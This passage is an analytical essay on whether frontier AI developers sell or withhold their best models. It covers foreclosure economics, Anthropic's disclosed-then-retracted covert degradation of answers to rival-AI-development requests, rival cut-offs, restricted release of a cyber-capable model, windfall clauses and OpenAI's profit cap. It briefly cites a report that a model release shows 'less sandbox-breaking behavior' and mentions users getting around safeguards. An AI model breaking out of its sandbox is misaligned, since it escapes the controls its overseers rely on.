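A developer with the best AI can rent it to other companies, or keep it and use it to run businesses of its own. Renting it out pays for the next model, but it also helps rivals catch up. Firms in other industries are much safer if they can rent the leader's AI than if they have to compete against it.

### The calculation

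Suppose Alder has just trained a new model. If Alder keeps it, it can still sell its old model, so it loses only part of its sales. In return, Alder's own businesses get an AI that nobody else can use. Alder should keep the new model if the extra profit in those businesses, plus the losses it avoids by not helping rivals, is more than the sales it loses.

The table gives two examples with invented numbers. In the first, the new model is good at office work and Alder owns a small accountancy firm. In the second, the model excels at financial trading and AI research, and Alder owns a trading firm.

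| $ billion | Office work | Trading and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Income from selling the new model | 50 | 50 |
| Income from selling only the old model | 20 | 20 |
| Profit from Alder's own business if it sells the new model | 2 | 10 |
| Profit from Alder's own business if it keeps the new model | 10 | 40 |
| Future profit lost by helping rivals | 5 | 25 |
| **Total if Alder sells** | **47** | **35** |
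| **Total if Alder keeps it** | **30** | **60** |

Keeping the model costs Alder $30 billion of sales in both cases. It gains only $13 billion in the first case but $55 billion in the second.

Both gains depend on Alder being ahead. If Birch has an equally good model, Alder's model gives its trading firm no special advantage, and rivals can get the same help from Birch. Alder would also lose more sales by withholding its new model, because customers could buy Birch's new model instead of Alder's old one. So a developer with close competitors has little reason to withhold its best model. A stronger self-improvement loop increases the reason to withhold, because the model's help becomes more valuable to rivals.

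The length of the lead affects which businesses are worth entering. A trading firm can profit from a better model on the first day, while an accountancy firm may need years to win clients. With a six-month lead, Alder would do better to use its AI for its own trading, without selling it to rival traders, and to sell it to accountancy firms.

Alder might also ration its AI because it is short of chips, even if it doesn't want to hurt anyone. If customers pay $10 for an hour of AI work and Alder's traders can earn $100 with it, Alder should give that hour to its traders. Each extra hour they get will earn less, and once it would earn under $10, Alder should sell the remaining hours.

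### Why landlords don't run the shops

In a forum debate about whether AI companies should trade with their own models, one participant asked why shopping centre owners lease units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Airports do the same with coffee shops. If the comparison holds, AI developers should be content to charge for access to their models instead of competing with their customers.

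The reply was that a shopping centre's owner makes money from the location, and that tenants have more and better ideas for using the space. Running a café would add little because margins are low and almost anyone can make coffee. The person replying accepted that many uses of AI are like this, but thought trading was different.

Suppose bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and $100 million a year of trades can exploit the gap. If only one trader knows about it, she makes $1 million a year. If a second trader finds out, their competition might narrow the gap to 0.5%, leaving $500,000 a year for the two to share. The opportunity would then be worth half as much in total, whereas coffee doesn't lose half its value when a second coffee shop opens next door.

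The participant who had raised shopping centres also asked how a developer could build a business that nobody could catch up with in 12 months, when it couldn't do that even in AI, its own speciality. This is a good argument against the idea that developers could take over whole industries, but it is weaker for trading, where a developer could take its profits and leave before anyone caught up.

### The single monopoly profit

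Economists have a more general argument for why a landlord, or any monopolist of an essential input, might not want to take over its customers' business. The argument, which scholars at the University of Chicago developed in the second half of the twentieth century, is that there is only one monopoly profit to take.

Suppose customers pay accountants $100 for a tax return. For each return, the accountants spend $30 on staff and offices and need Alder's AI, which costs Alder $10 to run. The accountants compete so hard that they make no profit. If Alder is the only seller of such AI, it can charge them $70 a return and make $60.

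If Alder drives out the accountants and does the work itself, it collects $100, spends $40 and makes the same $60 as before. If Alder is worse at the accountants' part of the job and spends $40 on it instead of $30, it makes $10 less on every return.

Alder would gain by taking over the accountants' work if it could do that work for less. If its AI could replace most of the staff and cut the cost from $30 to $5, Alder's profit would rise to $85 a return. But if the accountants could use the AI to make the same saving, Alder could raise its price to $95 and make the same $85 without taking over. By this argument, a monopolist will enter its customers' industry mainly when they are slow to make good use of what it sells. Alder could then drive the accountants out of business even while remaining willing to supply them.

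### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that Alder can charge each customer the full value that customer gets from its AI. In the earlier example with emails, programming and drug design, Alder had to charge everyone the same price, so it charged $51 an hour, served only the drug designers and made $5,000 a day. If it designed the drugs itself and blocked customers from doing so, it could charge programmers $11 an hour. That would add $1,000 a day to the $5,000 from drug design, provided Alder designed drugs as well as its customers did.

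It also fails when Alder can't credibly promise to stop selling. A trader would pay the full $1 million for the bitcoin strategy if no one else would be using it. But once Alder had the money, it could sell the strategy again to a second trader for up to $250,000. The first trader expects this and won't pay more than $250,000 either. Alder makes $500,000 by selling the strategy to both and $1 million by using it. An enforceable contract for exclusive use would solve the problem, but if customers don't trust Alder's contracts, it has more reason to keep its AI to itself.

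A third exception is a customer that might become a rival. A company that sells a coding app built on Alder's model can see which suggestions programmers accept, and might use this data to train its own model. Cutting the company off would lose Alder some sales now but could protect its AI business later.

Finally, Alder might gain by refusing to sell its AI even when it isn't the only supplier. Suppose Birch sells the same AI and competition keeps the price at its $10 cost. A tax return then costs $40 to produce, including the AI, and sells for $40. If Alder owns an accountancy firm and stops selling AI to other firms, they can buy only from Birch, which might raise its price to $20. Those firms then have to charge $50 per return. Alder's firm can charge the same and make $10 per return. But Alder would be tempted to start selling AI again at $19, and Birch won't raise its price unless it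 believes Alder will keep refusing to sell.

In the last two cases Alder would be practising foreclosure, which means shutting out a competitor by denying or degrading an input it needs. Refusing to sell does little damage if the competitor can buy something just as good elsewhere.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that blocked some requests about cybersecurity and biology. When one of these safeguards blocked a request, the user was told and got an answer from an older model. In the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic disclosed another safeguard that worked differently.

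The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under the safeguard, Fable 5 would give worse answers, without the user knowing, to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large language models. Anthropic could do this by altering the request, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining the model. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

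Anthropic pointed to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company said that enforcing the ban would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company is worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping others build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, but is uncertain how severe these risks are.

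Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that open-model researchers, AI safety experts and former Anthropic employees criticized the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Nathan Lambert called it appalling that Anthropic would secretly weaken a tool he used for his work.

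Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use the best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else. He said a company that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would ban its own researchers from using its top model for frontier work and give everyone else access. He thought the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But as Parker Whitfill suggested, a fast follower could use the best model to build a better one. Howard's rule would therefore do more to stop the leader from pulling away than to stop AI from improving.

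Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within about a day. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it apologised and said that blocked requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8. It had chosen invisible safeguards because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses, so those take longer to get right. Invisible safeguards could also be narrower, with fewer mistakes.

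Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also meant the restriction to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips, because the United States and its allies are ahead in chips and the software that runs on them.

### The rule that applies now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the safeguard for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, as covering a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips, building systems that train a model across many machines, and writing low-level code for certain non-standard chips. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers these requests instead and the user sees a notice. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have another model retry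 the request.

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic charges customers for these refusals even when the model produces no output, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it limited the model's abilities as well as access to them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, during training, the company held back gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. In those areas Fable 5.2 is about as good as Opus 5.5, a cheaper model. This limit would also apply to Anthropic's own researchers unless they used a different version.

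### Was it safety or foreclosure?

The safeguard resembled foreclosure, because Anthropic deliberately degraded an input that other AI developers wanted while its own researchers kept using it. But it would have done little damage to OpenAI or Google, which have their own frontier models. Smaller developers and university researchers had more to lose, although they could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's best model.

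Anthropic's motive is harder to judge, because a company would want to keep rivals from using its model for AI research whether it was worried about safety or competition. It was probably worried about both. A policy based only on safety would presumably exempt a rival with excellent safeguards, but Anthropic's developer guide restricts help with "competing AI models", however safe they are. A company trying only to protect its market share, though, would have little reason to limit its own model's research skills during training.

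The episode also shows how a developer could enforce a ban on building rival models, which was Whitfill's question. Automated checks can block requests for help building rivals while the developer sells the model for nearly everything else, so Alder may not have to choose between selling its model and withholding it.

Suppose that in the second example, only $2 billion of the $50 billion in sales comes from customers who want the model for trading or AI research. If Alder blocks those uses, it makes $48 billion from everyone else and $40 billion from its own trading firm. If some rivals get around the block and cost it $5 billion, its total is $83 billion, more than the $60 billion from keeping the model or the $35 billion from selling it freely.

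This would be harder in practice than in the example. A trader could break a job into pieces that look like ordinary statistics, and a broader block would annoy more customers. Alder would also struggle to present a ban on trading as a safety measure.

### Cutting off rivals

Anthropic had refused to supply competitors before. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes three cases, starting with Windsurf, a start-up that sold a coding app built on Claude. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy the start-up. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd "for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

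This case comes the closest of the three to foreclosure. Windsurf depended on other companies' models, and Anthropic was just starting to sell its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the same customers. But most companies would hesitate to supply a firm that their main rival was about to buy, and Windsurf could use other models.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models at coding, writing and safety. This was ordinary competition, since OpenAI could build GPT-5 without Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, whose staff were using Claude through the coding app Cursor to speed up their work. This block was closer to the Fable 5 safeguard because it denied a rival help with AI research, but xAI also had its own models.

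OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, just after SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*). In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI said it would end its contract with Cursor, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and said it wouldn't supply any future models. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

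OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought the social network. It noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI did this by distilling OpenAI's models.

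OpenAI's notice was unlikely to shut Cursor out of the market. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the traffic from Cursor's users, and Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI account or installing OpenAI's coding extension. This looks like a contract dispute between competitors, with little sign that it was shutting Cursor out. It also shows why refusing to supply a competitor has less effect when there are several suppliers, since Anthropic stood to gain the customers OpenAI gave up.

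### The limited release of Mythos

Claude Mythos is the best example of a developer withholding its strongest model from the public. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but kept it from general sale, partly because it was so good at getting past cyber defences. Anthropic let a small group of organisations use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that this group grew from about 50 to roughly 200 in early June.

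Anthropic then released the next version in two forms. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was only for approved partners. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, thought Anthropic released it partly to be first to market. The price fell to less than half that of the original Mythos.

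Mythos is still restricted mainly as a matter of safety policy. A shortage of compute can't explain the restriction, because Mythos is the same model as Fable, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists one price for both. Compute did affect access to Fable 5, which Anthropic planned to restore to its standard subscriptions once it had the capacity, according to i-SCOOP. Limited compute may also have been one reason the April release was small.

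That policy still gives Anthropic a commercial advantage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the restricted model, Mythos, powers Claude Security, which scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. Any business with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Claude Security. Anthropic therefore sells the results of Mythos's work to many customers who can't use the model directly, much as Alder might sell tax returns instead of AI. Anthropic can easily justify this on safety grounds, because a list of repairs is less dangerous than a model that can also write attacks.

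A rival security company has to get Anthropic's approval to use Mythos, or use a weaker model. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known software weaknesses, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The gap may be larger in practice, because Anthropic switched off Opus's safeguards for the test. An unnamed security company also told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tried. A company without Mythos would be at a disadvantage but could still compete. If Anthropic started refusing to approve security companies because they competed with Claude Security, it would be using its safety policy to foreclose competition.

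### Moving into customers' markets

Developers also compete with their customers while continuing to supply them. Cursor was one of Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. A year later, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, together more than 70%, according to figures quoted by Brookings. Claude Code took business from Cursor but didn't drive it out of the market, and SpaceX still paid $60 billion for Cursor.

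In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialist software and information to professionals, fell sharply. Investors could reasonably worry that a supplier had become a competitor, but Brookings thought the sell-off was probably an overreaction, because most law firms and financial companies would still want an outside vendor to check and maintain the software they depended on. The release was ordinary competition, since Anthropic was offering a new product and hadn't refused to supply anybody.

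The usual explanation for these moves is that developers make too little from selling models, not that they have a monopoly to extend. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year for investors in AI infrastructure to earn a 10% return. If competition keeps model prices low, developers may have to earn that money from applications. Anthropic's high margins on its newest models suggest the pressure is weaker than this explanation implies, but Anthropic spends most of that money on research.

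Anthropic's terms would allow it to go further. They forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which could cover a legal or coding app as well as a rival model. Google's and OpenAI's equivalent rules are narrower and cover competing models. As Anthropic enters more markets, more of its customers could end up breaking its terms without changing what they do.

Those customers' main protection is a choice of suppliers. Brookings argues that a refusal to sell can destroy a rival only if the rival has no other supplier. In early 2026, an app maker that lost access to Claude could switch to similarly good models from OpenAI or Google. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the $37 billion market for business customers, and all three were moving into applications, so each might have a reason to refuse the same app maker. The app maker could then use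 a Chinese open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw once the weights are public. That would be enough for a firm whose customers accept AI a few months behind the best, but not for one competing with the leader's own product in a market where customers pay for the best model.

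## Could a developer afford to break its contracts?

An app maker that relies on the leader's AI would want a contract, and so would the leader's investors and chip suppliers. But a contract protects them only if breaking it would leave the leader worse off than keeping it.

Alder could get out of a contract by paying damages much smaller than its gains, by finding a gap in the contract or the law, or by becoming too powerful for anyone to force it to comply. Paying damages requires only AI that earns a lot of money. Finding gaps requires good legal work, which human lawyers can already do. AI might find more gaps, but the other side could use AI too, unless Alder kept its best model to itself. Defying a judgment would require AI that gave Alder power over the government, a much more demanding condition.

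### When breaking a contract pays

Suppose Alder has promised to supply AI to a hospital for $10 an hour, and a trading firm offers $100 for the same hours. The hospital can buy similar AI from Birch for $15. A court would try to make the hospital as well off as if Alder had kept its promise, so the damages are $5 an hour. Alder earns $90 an hour more by switching customers, so after paying damages it is $85 an hour better off, and the hospital is no worse off.

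Economists call this efficient breach, which means breaking a contract because paying damages costs less than performing it. The breach does no harm in this example because the hospital gets full compensation.

Alder can afford to break its contract because Birch sells a substitute. If nobody else sold one, and each lost hour cost the hospital $200, Alder would do better to keep its promise. A court might also order Alder to supply the AI, which English courts do most often when the buyer can't get the same thing elsewhere. So as long as courts work, some supply contracts would be more expensive for a developer to break if it had no rivals.

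Efficient breach is a bigger problem when the injured party can't prove how much it lost, as with a promise to give away profits that nobody has made yet.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract to give away part of any extremely large profits. It suggested 1% of world output as a rough threshold for "extremely large", or about $1.2 trillion a year today. Its illustrative scale works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits in its band.

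| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the developer gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A developer whose profits were 2% of world output would give away about 10% of those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues also give the example of a developer that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion that year.

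They argue that a developer might sign because the expected cost is low at the time of signing. For a developer with a 1% chance of owing that $488 billion every year from 2060, the expected cost in 2019, discounted at 10% a year, would be about $650 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. In return, the developer might recruit staff more easily and face less pressure for new taxes or regulation.

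But the cost of signing rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted developers to sign early. For the same reason, a developer that had signed would be more tempted to break the promise as the payments got closer.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause would be binding in the United States, where courts favour promises to charities. They also address the most obvious ways of avoiding payment. If Alder moved its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could apply to the whole group's combined profits. If it tried to pay its shareholders first, it would break the law, because dividends must come from what is left after its debts. If it sold the AI, the sale price would count towards its profits.

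### The problem with remedies

The clause looks harder to enforce in England, where *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that a lack of remedies could make it "practically unenforceable". The post is part of a series by a law student who shelved the project in 2023. It covers only English law, though other common-law countries have broadly similar rules on remedies.

If Alder had already reported windfall profits and refused to pay, a judge would have little reason to doubt the size of the debt. An early breach would be a harder case, for example if Alder sold the technology before earning much from it. The charity would have to prove that it had lost a share of profits larger than any company has ever made, and Alder would hold most of the evidence.

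English courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not when the chance is only "remote speculation". Suppose a clause promises a charity 10% of a developer's profits above some level, and a well-informed expert sees a 20% chance that the technology will earn $1 trillion above that level. If the developer breaks the contract, the charity's expected loss is $20 billion. A judge who thinks the chance is 1% would award $1 billion, and one who considers it too speculative would award nothing.

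The charity would prefer an order forcing Alder to keep its promise. English judges usually grant one only if money wouldn't be adequate compensation, and Alder's promise was to pay money. They won't grant one for a pure gift, or make Alder break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

Alder could use that last rule. Suppose its insiders expect one division to be worth $1 trillion, while everyone else values it at $50 billion. Alder sells the division to Cedar, which hasn't signed a windfall clause, in exchange for new Cedar shares, and gives those shares to its own shareholders. To reverse the sale, the charity would have to prove that the division was really worth enough to trigger the clause, that Alder knew or should have known this, and that Cedar acted in bad faith.

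But this would often be a bad deal for Alder's shareholders, because Cedar's existing owners would share the windfall. If Cedar was worth $50 billion before the sale, Alder's shareholders would own half of the combined company, and their half would be worth $525 billion, compared with the $900 billion they would have kept under a 10% clause. The sale would leave them better off only if Cedar was worth less than about $6 billion. A company that small might look like a front, and English courts can disregard a sham company that exists to avoid a court order. The trick would work better if the same investors already owned much of both companies.

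### Possible repairs

The English critique's author suggests several ways to strengthen the clause, though most have weaknesses.

The contract could state that both sides consider a windfall realistic, so that Alder couldn't later call it speculation. But English courts refuse to enforce penalties out of all proportion to the injured party's interests. A judge who doubted the windfall would come might see a claim for billions of dollars as such a penalty. The author thinks a court would probably reject the provision.

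A panel of experts could set the damages instead of a judge. Alder would want sceptics on the panel, and even good forecasters disagree about AI. Alder would also know more about its own systems than the experts did, so it could break the contract when it thought they were undervaluing the technology.

Promising shares instead of cash might work better. Courts are more willing to order a company to hand over a special class of shares, because the charity can't buy them elsewhere. Alder's shareholders might have to approve the change, though, and approval is easier to get before a windfall looks likely. The contract could also give the charity duties in return, so that the promise isn't purely a gift.

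Another approach is to find and close gaps in advance. The contract could require Alder to tell the charity before transferring any AI technology, which would give the charity time to ask a court to stop the transfer. Alder could still transfer the technology in secret, but the charity could then show that Alder had broken the contract without having to prove bad faith.

Specific rules like this matter more in England than in the United States. American contract law includes a general duty of good faith, which could close some unforeseen loopholes. English courts rarely assume such a duty, and when a contract states one, they have often interpreted it narrowly. The author doubts that Alder would need advanced AI to find a way out of its contracts, because a team of skilled lawyers might manage it.

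Competition law could also release a developer from its windfall clause. If many developers signed these clauses and encouraged others to do the same, Britain's competition regulator might treat this as an illegal arrangement between competitors, which would make the clauses void. The author considers this unlikely, but a developer that had just made a windfall would have a strong incentive to argue that its clause was illegal.

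### What breaking the clause would cost

Suppose Alder expects to make $1 trillion next year, and a clause requires it to pay out 10% of that. Keeping the promise would cost $100 billion. Alder could instead move the technology out of the clause's reach now. If it sees a 30% chance that a court would make it pay half of what it would have owed, it expects to pay $15 billion in damages, plus perhaps $1 billion in legal fees. Breaking the promise therefore appears to save $84 billion.

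Better courts would reduce what Alder saves by breaking its promise, but they couldn't make breaking it much more expensive than keeping it. Even if Alder were certain to lose and pay in full, it would owe only $100 billion plus fees. Damages compensate the charity but don't punish Alder, so the main reasons to keep the promise have to come from something other than the threat of a lawsuit.

If Alder breaks its contracts, suppliers, investors and customers might trust it less. Suppose they demand better terms or leave, and this costs Alder $40 billion. There might also be a 20% chance of an injunction that stops Alder from selling the AI for three months. Alder would then lose a quarter of the year's $1 trillion, or $250 billion, so the expected cost of this risk is $50 billion.

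| Cost of breaking the promise | Expected cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Legal fees | $1 billion | $16 billion |
| Lost partners and worse terms | $40 billion | $56 billion |
| Risk of an injunction | $50 billion | $106 billion |

Keeping the promise is now slightly cheaper than breaking it. An injunction would be especially powerful because Alder makes so much money. If an injunction were certain, a single month without sales would cost Alder about as much as it hoped to save by breaking the promise.

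Personal liability could also deter a breach, even if it added little to the company's costs. A director who knowingly defies a court order can go to prison for contempt. Although shareholders might gain $84 billion from the breach, the people who have to carry it out could refuse because of that risk.

These costs would shrink as Alder became more independent. If it had its own chip factories and enough cash to do without partners, the total would fall to $66 billion, and to $16 billion if the government also wouldn't enforce an injunction. If Alder could safely ignore the courts altogether, it would pay nothing. So a developer might be able to break its contracts cheaply well before it was powerful enough to defy the state openly.

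Today's developers are far from that kind of independence. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026), and has to keep raising money from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and other investors. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* reports that in OpenAI's April 2026 funding round, Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. If OpenAI broke a contract with one of these companies, the others would worry about their own.

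Investors might not mind OpenAI breaking a promise to a charity, though. Alder's investors would get more of its profits if it escaped its windfall clause, so the $40 billion in the table may be too high. Without that $40 billion, breaking the promise would cost Alder even less.

### Why a rich developer might keep its word

A developer that makes $1 trillion and gives away $100 billion still has $900 billion. Its owners would hardly notice the difference in their lives, and they might value being known for keeping their word. Even at the highest rate on O'Keefe and colleagues' scale, the developer keeps half of every extra dollar it earns.

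The government might also take the money if the developer kept it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that mass unemployment and concentrated wealth could create immense pressure to tax or seize the developer's assets. If breaking the clause raised the chance of a $250 billion tax from 20% to 60%, it would add $100 billion to Alder's expected tax bill, as much as honoring the clause would cost.

This argument works best for a developer with a secure lead. If Birch were close behind and hadn't signed a clause, Alder might need the $100 billion to buy enough chips to stay ahead. Investors might also prefer Birch because it could offer them a bigger share of its profits. To reduce this problem, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the charity in shares that rank behind those of new investors.

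The argument is also weaker for promises that aren't about money. If Alder had agreed to share its best models with another company, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, it might lose its lead by keeping that promise.

A developer rich enough to keep its promises easily could also afford to fight their enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest letting the charity use any AI that would give the developer an advantage in court, and choosing courts in countries with strong legal systems. These measures would help against a developer with clever lawyers, but much less if no government was willing to confront it.

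### Would developers stick to a clause during a race?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled whether competing developers would want to sign a windfall clause, and whether they would still want to once they knew who was ahead. Each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins, and the winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

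Suppose Alder's capability is 0.2 higher than Birch's, and each company values its own safe win at 1 and the other's at half that. In the model, Alder wins with a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Alder's expected payoff is 0.4 and Birch's is 0.2.

Now suppose both companies have promised to give away 75% of the prize, and they value a dollar given to good causes half as much as a dollar they keep. Winning safely is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.5, so they have much less reason to cut corners on safety. In the model, Alder raises its safety level to 1, which eliminates the risk of disaster. Compared with having no clause, Alder's expected payoff rises to 0.625 and Birch's to 0.5.

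Bova and colleagues find that developers often have a stronger reason to sign once they know one another's capabilities. The leader might want to give away less but would rarely want to abandon the clause. They conclude that a clause signed early would be credible.

However, this doesn't apply to a leader that is very far ahead. If Alder's lead was 0.5 or more, it could win with perfect safety even without a clause, so signing one would only cost it money. A developer whose self-improving AI had put it far ahead of everyone else would be in this position.

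The model also lacks a reason for the winner to pay. Once Alder has won safely, it gets 0.625 if it keeps its promise and 1 if it doesn't. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that developers have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves because they gain so much from a safer race. But that incentive doesn't make a contract enforceable in court.

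To persuade developers to sign, Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if all competitors join. That condition makes sense in the model, but in England it would make regulators more likely to treat the clause as an illegal arrangement between competitors.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

No developer has had to make payments under a windfall clause, but OpenAI made a similar promise. When it created a company to raise money from investors, OpenAI (2019) limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Staff returns were also limited, and any returns beyond these limits would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI added that it might update the arrangement as the world changed.

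OpenAI negotiated its profit cap separately with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI hadn't acknowledged this increase. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times after ten years.

Newer investors wanted the cap removed. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company without caps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. SoftBank could have cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports.

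In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Sam Altman told staff that the profit cap had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. This is reasonable if competition keeps any one company's profits from becoming enormous, but the cap would be needed if self-improvement left one developer dominant.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). This was 26% of the company, and the foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years (OpenAI, *Our structure*). At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

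In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz objected that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to the company's profits. Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and staff to $2 trillion in total.

| Total payout to all owners | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the company |
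|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation's rights to further shares could increase the last figure. But with these numbers, the foundation gets more under the new arrangement if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much less if it makes a windfall, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

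OpenAI changed the promise by agreement. The nonprofit's board approved the new structure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted it. Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against the change failed, according to Outlook Business. In the example of Alder, dependence on investors meant having more to lose by breaking a promise, but it gave OpenAI a reason to drop one, because the promise limited what those investors could earn.

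## The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement, a contract written for the arrival of AGI

OpenAI made promises about AGI in its agreement with Microsoft as well as in its profit cap. It has licensed its technology to Microsoft since 2019, and for most of that time a clause in the agreement would have taken rights away from Microsoft if OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft had agreed to the clause in advance, so using it wouldn't have been a breach of contract, and OpenAI would have owed no damages.

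### What Microsoft would have lost

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

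The 36-page contract, which later became an exhibit in Musk's case, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI used the same definition on its website, where it said that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. Such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as VentureBeat quotes it. IP is intellectual property, such as software and trained models. Microsoft could therefore have kept selling OpenAI's older models, but not the AGI system.

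According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of AGI. Microsoft may have accepted it because AGI seemed a long way off. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had told colleagues in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would profit mainly from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

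### A definition in dollars

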